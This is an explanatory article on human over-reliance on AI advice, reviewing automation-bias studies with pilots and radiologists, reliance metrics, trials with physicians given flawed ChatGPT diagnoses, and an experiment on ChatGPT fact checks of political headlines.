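# Over-reliance on AI advice about what is true and false

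## What over-reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means following a verdict, answer or prediction from an AI system when it is wrong and one could have judged better without it. Under-reliance is the opposite fault of rejecting correct advice and keeping one's own wrong judgment. In both cases the AI system advises and a person decides. Psychologists studied the problem among pilots and forecasters long before large language models, the AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. People now ask these systems whether a headline, a rumour or a statement is true. They also see AI verdicts they didn't ask for, for instance above search results.

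Counting how often people accept wrong verdicts from AI is a misleading way to measure over-reliance, because accepting a wrong verdict can be reasonable, and because the people who ask for verdicts may already have been better or worse judges than everyone else. Asking people how much they trust AI is also inadequate. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour: a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated trust in an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice (r = .425).

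### Automation bias

The older evidence comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happens when a computer takes over part of a pilot's monitoring. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, when a person follows the system's recommendation without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it.

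In the NASA report *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted six times.

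Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong recommendations, students followed an average of 3.92, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six. The aid was still worth having despite these new errors, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Overestimating the aid does not explain why students followed it, since they estimated that it announced about 81% of events and it actually announced 94%.

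Attention may explain the errors if an inflated opinion of the machine does not. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and gave attention the central role, reporting that people monitor a system less closely when they have to handle several tasks at once. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still reduce some errors. In a second experiment by Skitka, explaining the two kinds of error to participants beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission. Neither adding a second crew member nor ordering participants to verify every recommendation reduced the errors.

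Professional pilots also over-relied on automated aids when Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly computerised aircraft through simulated flights with similar failures. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did double-check more and make fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared, which suggests the aid's message influenced what they believed they had seen.

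These experiments are a poor match for a person reading the news. The students had gauges they knew to be right, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was plainly a mistake. Someone who asks an AI system about a headline usually has no comparable source to check the answer against.

### Aversion and appreciation

Research on forecasting seems to show the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict, among other things, how well applicants to a business school had later done there. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts with feedback, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the studies were their own.

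The model forecast more accurately than humans in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger on the business school task and 90–97% larger on a task about airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Most participants who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and they were also less likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model forecast. Seeing a human make larger mistakes mostly did not lower confidence in the human.

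People often cite this work as proof that humans distrust algorithms in general, and it does not show that. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that the control groups, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than the human. Their own first experiment kept the advice identical and changed only its label. Participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The researchers measured the weight on advice:

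(final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who starts at 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and moves to 152 has a weight on advice of 9/20, or 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's estimate and 0.30 when the same number was labeled as other people's. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

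How much people rely on a system's advice depends on whether they have seen it fail, whose judgment it would replace, and whether they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly.

People can appreciate an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. The 163 pounds was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound from the truth. Even advice from a single randomly chosen person should get a weight of about 0.5, so participants who gave this average a weight of 0.45 used it too little, even though they preferred the algorithm. Judging whether people follow advice too much requires a standard for how much they should follow it.

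### When following wrong advice is no mistake

Suppose a person judges whether each of 100 claims is true or false and gets 60 right. An AI system gets 80 of the same claims right, and it is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. The claims then divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Person wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

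Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 44 of 100 claims, and the AI is right on 32 of these and the person on 12. A person who can't tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong should switch to the AI's answer every time, which gives 80 correct answers. Switching at random half the time gives 70 on average, and never switching gives 60. The person who always switches accepts the AI's verdict on all 20 claims where it is wrong, and on 12 of those abandons a correct answer. An observer who counts these errors will see a great deal of over-reliance, even though rejecting verdicts without knowing which were wrong would have lowered the person's score on average.

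According to Schemmer and colleagues, when people should follow an AI system depends on the kinds of error it makes. If its errors are random, meaning no one can detect a pattern in them, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic and a person can learn to recognise them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a related distinction between assessing reliance by outcome (whether the AI was right this time) and by strategy (whether following it was sensible given what the person could know). The two assessments differ whenever a sensible strategy leads someone to follow a wrong answer.

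A person who could spot all of the AI's errors would switch in the 32 useful cases, keep their own answer in the 12 harmful ones, and get 92 right. Researchers call it complementarity when human and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone, which here means getting more than 80 right. How far above 80 the person can get depends on the assumption that the two make errors independently. If the AI's 20 errors all fell among the person's 40, the person could correct none of them and would get at most 80 right.

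### The two reliance rates

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, but it is a poor one because people can agree with the AI without relying on it. In the example, someone who never looked at the AI's verdicts would agree with 56 of them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports both this agreement fraction and a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. To compute the switch fraction, the experimenter must record the person's answer before showing the advice.

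A switch fraction counts switches to correct advice and switches to wrong advice together, and Schemmer and colleagues measure the two separately. Among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps the correct answer. Under-reliance is the amount by which relative AI reliance falls short of 100%, and over-reliance is the amount by which relative self-reliance does.

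With *a* for the rate of switching to correct advice and *k* for the rate of keeping a correct answer, the person in the example ends with

48 + 32*a* + 12*k*

correct answers. Take someone who switches in 75% of the useful cases and resists in 50% of the harmful ones. Both rates sound respectable. The result is 48 + 24 + 6 = 78, which is well above the 60 that the person managed alone and still below the 80 that the AI manages alone. To do better than the AI while switching in only 75% of the useful cases, the person would have to resist more than two thirds of the harmful ones.

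The person who scored 78 switched to the AI's answer on 30 of the 44 disagreements, two fewer than the ideal 32, so following the AI too often doesn't explain the shortfall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates what people lose by following at the wrong rate from what they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad, and compares both with what a rational decision-maker would achieve from the same information. If that decision-maker could score 92, someone with perfect judgment who could switch only 30 times would score 90. The person who scored 78 would then have lost two correct answers by switching too rarely and twelve by failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling them to trust AI less would help only if they stopped making the harmful switches and kept making the useful ones.

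Schemmer and colleagues tried out their two rates on hotel reviews. Participants judged whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or fake, saw an AI verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdicts, those who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer 29.6% of the time. Those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 71.9% of the time, which means they switched in the other 28.1% of cases. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but the similar switching rates suggest that participants were reluctant to change their minds and that the quality of the advice made little difference.

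A second group saw the same verdicts with the influential words in each review highlighted. These participants switched to correct advice in 38.9% of cases and to wrong advice in 30.6%. This group did show a modest gap between the two rates, but the rise in switching to correct advice only just reached statistical significance. People with AI advice did not do significantly better than people alone in either group.

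Raising one of the two rates can easily lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples took up correct advice more often than participants who saw only which features had mattered to the AI. They also held on to correct answers less often than participants who saw no explanation. Anything that makes an AI system more persuasive will tend to have both effects, so a study that reported only the first would look like a success. The rates also differ a good deal between tasks, so no single figure for over-reliance could be right for all of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), when wrong advice came without an explanation, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases.

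### Discernment

Studies of misinformation often show participants a mixture of true and false headlines and measure discernment instead. Discernment is the percentage of true headlines that people believe minus the percentage of false headlines that they believe. Someone who believes 70% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 percentage points. A similar measure counts the headlines that people would share rather than the ones they believe.

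When half the items are true and half are false, accuracy equals 50% plus half the discernment. In the example, the person who gets 60 claims right has a discernment of 20 points, and the AI that gets 80 right has a discernment of 60 points.

The subtraction distinguishes advice that improves people's judgment from advice that only makes them more suspicious. If a fact-checking tool lowers belief in false headlines from 50% to 40% and belief in true headlines from 70% to 60%, discernment stays at 20 percentage points. People have become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Discernment can be measured without asking for an answer before the advice, but a researcher who has only the final discernment cannot tell who changed their mind, or whether a person who believes a false headline got the belief from the AI or already had it. Reliance rates and discernment measure different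 things, so a study may do well to report both.

### Why advice about truth is a hard case

Forecasters eventually find out whether their forecasts were right. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants lost confidence in the model because they saw the true result after every practice forecast. People who ask an AI system whether a politician really said something usually don't find out if the verdict was wrong. Most users of AI fact checks therefore resemble the control group, which had never seen the model err and was more willing to choose it. They also have little chance to learn which kinds of claim the system gets wrong, and they would need to know this to judge when to reject its advice.

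Often the person also cannot check the verdict on the spot. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they let a person check the AI's answer. In their example of a maze, a person told only that a path to the exit exists must either believe the AI system or solve the maze, but can check a path the system has drawn by tracing it. Most of the tasks that researchers have studied, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, offer no comparable way to check the answer. Factual questions are a partial exception, because a passage from a trusted source can settle some of them quickly. This works far better for a quotation or a date than for a story that broke an hour ago, and it does not work at all for judging whether a stranger is lying.

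People also bring existing beliefs to claims about the world, but they seldom have any about a stranger's weight. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. In the example, the person and the AI were both wrong on eight claims. Neither reliance rate includes these claims, because the AI offered no different answer to switch to. An AI verdict that confirms a false belief can still do harm by making the person more confident in it, but researchers can detect this only if they ask about confidence as well as the answer.

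### Exposure to advice, the offer of advice, and who asks

So far this section has covered people who are shown the advice. Outside the laboratory, some people seek out AI verdicts (optional exposure) and others are shown them without asking (forced exposure). An experiment on ChatGPT fact checks of political headlines and another on a lie-detection algorithm both included groups who could choose whether to see the AI's judgment. Such experiments allow several comparisons that are easy to confuse.

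A researcher can randomly assign people to see AI advice on every item or on none. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' judgments that is too large to be due to chance must come from the advice. This comparison measures the average effect of a platform attaching verdicts to everything, including the effect on people who would never have asked for advice.

A researcher can also randomly assign people to have or not have the option of asking an AI. Random assignment again makes the groups alike, so the difference between them measures the effect of making the tool available. The effect will often look small, because the average includes people who were offered the tool but didn't use it.

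Researchers can also compare people in the group with the option to ask who did so with those who did not. Who asked was not decided at random, so the two sets of people may differ in ways the advice did not cause. Those who ask may be less sure of themselves, more interested in politics, or already inclined to believe what they are asking about. Such a difference is called a selection effect.

Comparing readers who ask an AI system about headlines with readers who don't can make helpful advice look harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that three in ten readers would ask if they could. Without advice, these readers believe 50% of false headlines and the rest believe 30%, for an average of 36%. If advice lowers the askers' figure to 40%, they still believe more false headlines than the non-askers, so an observer might wrongly conclude that AI advice makes people gullible. A randomised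 experiment would instead compare readers who were offered the AI system with readers who weren't. Their averages would be 33% and 36%, correctly indicating a small improvement. Dividing this three-point difference by the share of readers who asked (0.3) gives the ten-point benefit to the askers, provided that the offer itself has no effect on people who decline it.

Forced and optional exposure can have different effects for several reasons at once. When exposure is optional, only people who ask for the advice see it, and they may ask about different items, since people tend to ask about headlines that seem doubtful. They may also pay closer attention to an answer they requested. Randomly assigning people to forced or optional exposure can show whether the effects differ, but not why. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the advice on people who want it by letting everyone ask and then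 withholding the answer from a random half of the requests.

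## Radiologists and physicians given wrong AI suggestions

Medicine is a useful comparison with AI fact checks because doctors have trained for years to make the judgments that AI advises them on, and a biopsy or the course of an illness often shows later whether they were right. If training and feedback were enough to protect people from wrong AI advice, doctors should resist it. However, researchers rarely wait for the patient's outcome, and some conditions have no decisive test, so several experiments with radiologists treated the combined opinion of experts as the correct answer.

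### Planted ratings on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS that helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers had chosen its ratings. The first ten were all correct, which established the system's credibility, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

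| Readers | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow the supposed AI when it suggested a category that was too high.

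Some of the fall from about 80% to 20% may not be due to over-reliance. The researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. They also chose a different rating in roughly a fifth of the cases where the AI suggested the correct one.

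If the percentages in the table hold for the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right overall, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The planted suggestions, which readers were told came from an AI, were right on 70%. On average, the first two groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones. They accepted too many wrong suggestions, but they also rejected too many correct ones.

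*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI annotations and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Extensive experience seems to have protected readers completely here, though 30 readings per group is very few. A false alarm is also easier to catch than a missed aneurysm, because the reader can look closely at the spot the AI has marked.

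When an AI system misses a cancer, it marks nothing for the radiologist to check. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment on such misses. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias is largely a matter of attention, and resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's simulated flights.

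Dratsch suggested several safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They included showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The last is doubtful, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues.

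### Physicians given wrong answers by ChatGPT

Unlike a mammography system, which gives a rating, a large language model can give a diagnosis with a fluent argument for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians who had learned to evaluate such arguments could resist wrong ones. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

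Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a rubric that covered the diagnoses they considered, their evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. Physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-recommendation group, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group.

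The gap between the groups on the altered cases was probably greater than 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had correct advice on those three cases, so physicians given wrong advice could have scored lower simply because they lacked that help. Without a group that had no AI, the trial cannot show how many physicians abandoned a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right.

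The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Making the advice optional did not prevent the harm. The trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm, because no group was required to see the advice.

A second trial tested two cues meant to help physicians notice the errors. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the cues. One showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of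 three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike a general warning to trust AI less, a rating for each case can show a physician *when* to do so. People lacked this information in the earlier example of 100 claims, where the best they could do was switch every time. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear how much the rating contributed. Planted errors are also a favourable test of the rating, because three other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

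### Doctors who gained little from good advice

Experiments with planted errors are designed to find people following bad advice. Other experiments gave doctors the unaltered output of an accurate system, and the doctors did not benefit.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose up to six difficult cases in an hour, using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

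Some physicians may have seen excellent advice and rejected it, but others may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced that score, while the physicians wrote their own. The rubric also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. A language model can easily do this at length, but a physician with an hour for six cases may not bother. The trial shows that access to a good model is not enough to make physicians better at diagnosis, but it does not show how much of the shortfall is due to under-reliance.

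*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because all the radiologists who saw an AI prediction for a given X-ray saw the same one. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI system's probability estimates. They treated the average judgment of five specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

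The radiologists used the AI's predictions, which brought their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. On average they became no more accurate, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure themselves and reduced it among those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' estimates by 4.0%.

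To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines both sources of information correctly. Their model works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(factor by which the AI's prediction should change the odds) + *d* × log(own odds)

For the ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1. A *b* above 1 means giving the AI too much weight. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1, but their *b* was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight.

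Besides underweighting the AI's prediction, the radiologists made the mistake of treating it as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone cannot explain why good predictions did harm, because someone who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it.

In an invented example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI's prediction would multiply these odds by 4 if it were independent evidence. But the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply them by only 1.2, which gives a probability of about 29%. A radiologist who overlooks this overlap but gives the AI only half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and arrives at 40%, moving too far towards the AI's prediction despite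 underweighting it.

A reader can make the same mistake with a headline. If they doubt a story because no major newspaper has reported it, and an AI system calls it false for the same reason, the system's verdict should add little to their doubt.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's output with their own judgment better. That may be hard to teach, because the radiologists had already seen 50 example cases with the AI's output and a description of its accuracy, and paying some of them to be accurate made no significant difference.

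### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and could then revise it. The AI flagged a finding as present when its confidence was at least 60%.

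Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with 71% of its flags, and those who judged first agreed with 65%. Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% confidence threshold gives a sharper test. The AI's confidence is nearly the same for both, but only those above the threshold get a flag, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at that point suggests that the flag itself had an effect. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output from the start and 11 points among those who judged first.

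Judging first reduced agreement with correct and incorrect output alike. On the findings where the experts' answer was most reliable, the results were:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so the small loss in the first column outweighed the larger gain in the second. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the output immediately and 90% for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone reached 94%. These figures are high partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays.

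The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which is about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. They called its output useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the group that saw it immediately. Judging first seems to have made them reluctant to revise a diagnosis, and it did not obviously help them tell good advice from bad. It also made little difference to findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists agreed with 67% of the AI's flags for these findings when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they judged first, perhaps because they examined these findings carefully either way.

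Other experiments give only mixed evidence that judging before seeing the AI's advice makes a difference. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay people, in which judging first slightly improved predictions, made no detectable difference, or reduced reliance on wrong advice. In part of the later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it. Across the whole experiment, the researchers found no evidence that the order of the readings affected the quality of diagnoses.

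Some experiments measure reliance by recording people's first answer, showing them advice, and counting how many switch. If recording an answer makes people less willing to change it, these experiments will understate how much people rely on advice they see before answering, such as an AI answer above search results.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

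In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not list checking headlines as a high-risk use.

Article 14's requirement on awareness is modest, and the article sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch. A provider could meet the requirement with a general warning. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had spent 20 hours learning about the strengths and faults of language models, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The second trial suggests that physicians benefit from cues that include a rating of each recommendation.

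## ChatGPT fact checks under political headlines

Doctors can fall back on years of training when an AI system is wrong, but people reading an unfamiliar political headline have little to go on beyond whether it seems plausible. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how ChatGPT's fact checks affect such judgments in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in PNAS. Some participants saw a fact check under every headline, some saw one only if they pressed a button, and some saw none.

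### The experiment

The survey company Qualtrics recruited 2,159 people to match the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. They all judged the same 40 political news stories, which looked like Facebook posts. The 20 true stories came from mainstream outlets such as The New York Times and Fox News, and the 20 false ones came from the fact-checking site Snopes. Half the stories favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans.

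About half of the participants answered yes or no to whether they believed each headline, and the rest answered whether they would share it. The researchers kept the two questions apart because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share. In both groups, participants saw either no fact checks, ChatGPT's fact check under every headline (forced exposure), a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact check (optional exposure), or fact checks that people had written. The researchers told participants when the fact checks came from ChatGPT.

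ChatGPT's answers date from January 2023, when the public version ran on a model called GPT-3.5. The researchers entered each headline once and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. Three of them then sorted the answers:

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

When ChatGPT answered "unsure", it often said that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. The true stories were more recent than the false ones, so GPT-3.5's training text may have covered fewer of them. The researchers call this the "breaking news problem", which affects any model that judges events it has no data on.

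Although these answers look poor, participants could have gained a lot from them if they had known how to interpret them. Of the 22 headlines that ChatGPT labelled false, 18 were false, and of the 15 it was unsure about, 13 were true. A reader who believed every headline except those labelled false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, or 85%. Participants without fact checks had a discernment of about 39 points, which corresponds to roughly 70% correct. Those who saw the fact checks had no way of knowing that "unsure" usually meant "true", and the pattern may be due to which stories the researchers happened to choose.

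### No benefit on average

Compared with having no fact checks, discernment between true and false headlines changed by the following number of percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, forced | −4.5 (−10.0 to 0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
| ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 (−5.5 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to 2.9) |
| Human fact checks | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) | +9.0 (4.9 to 13.3) |

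None of the four ChatGPT results is statistically significant. However, the interval for the forced result for belief rules out an improvement of more than about one point, but not a fall of ten. This is strong evidence that these fact checks did not help, but only weak evidence that they did no harm.

Discernment fell less when the fact checks were optional, but this may be because participants opened only about half of them, rather than because people use advice better when they have asked for it. If a fact check has the same effect whether or not someone requested it, the optional condition should show about half the effect of the forced condition, or roughly −2.4 points. The observed change of −0.3 points is easily compatible with that.

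### Over-reliance on some answers and neglect of others

The averages hide large differences between ChatGPT's answers. DeVerna and colleagues compared belief in the forced and control conditions for each combination of headline and answer. Their regression estimates, which adjust for age and education, are:

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
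| True | "True" | 3 | +4.8 |
| True | "Unsure" | 13 | +1.2 |
| True | "False" | 4 | −12.0 |
| False | "False" | 18 | +2.9 |
| False | "Unsure" | 2 | +9.8 |

The main, unadjusted analysis found two significant effects on belief. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false fell by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7), and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points (1.7 to 16.4).

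The fall of 12.8 points is over-reliance in the strict sense, because people in the control group, who had no help, judged these four headlines better than people who had read ChatGPT's answer.

Participants made the opposite mistake with the 18 false headlines that were correctly labeled "false". The labels should have reduced belief in these headlines but did not. The estimated rise of 2.9 points is probably noise, since its standard error is 3.0 points after the regression accounts for each participant judging many headlines. Participants who would have believed these headlines without help apparently still believed them with the correct answer directly underneath.

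Oddly, the "false" label reduced belief in true headlines but not in false ones. This may be because people believed the true headlines far more often to begin with, so belief in them had more room to fall. That would explain a smaller fall for false headlines, but not the lack of any fall. People who believe an implausible headline may also be harder to persuade that it is false. Human fact checks barely reduced belief in false headlines either, so ChatGPT is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

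When the five regression estimates are weighted by the number of headlines, the overall fall of 4.5 points consists of an average 0.9-point fall in belief in true headlines and an average 3.6-point rise in belief in false ones. Belief in true headlines fell so little because small gains on 16 of them offset much of the loss on the four that ChatGPT mislabelled. Correcting those four errors would therefore have removed only about half of the overall fall.

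The effect of the "unsure" answers is hard to explain. If readers took "it is possible" as a mild endorsement, belief in the 13 true headlines with the same kind of answer should also have risen, but it hardly changed. If unsure answers instead pulled people towards the middle, belief in those true headlines should have fallen. Only two false headlines got unsure answers, so the rise in belief may have more to do with those two stories, or the exact wording of the two answers, than with uncertainty in general. The researchers note that in earlier work, by contrast, people tended to read an uncertain fact check as a sign that a claim was false.

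Participants in the sharing group were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT labelled true and 9.8 points more willing to share false headlines that it labelled uncertain. They were not significantly less willing to share true headlines that it labelled false.

### People who opened the fact checks

Participants in the optional condition who judged belief opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 fact checks, or 54%. Few participants were close to this average. In the belief and sharing groups together, 52% of participants opened more than half of the fact checks, averaging 36.7, while the rest averaged 7.5. Participants opened fact checks for true and false headlines about equally often, so they did not single out the headlines that most needed checking.

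Belief in headlines whose fact check a participant had opened differed from belief in the others as follows:

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Opened minus unopened (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +7.5 | −1.5 to 16.4 |
| True | "Unsure" | +5.5 | −3.7 to 14.5 |
| True | "False" | −16.6 | −26.3 to −7.2 |
| False | "False" | +29.4 | 20.8 to 37.9 |
| False | "Unsure" | +28.1 | 18.4 to 38.1 |

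Participants were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had opened a fact check that correctly labelled it false.

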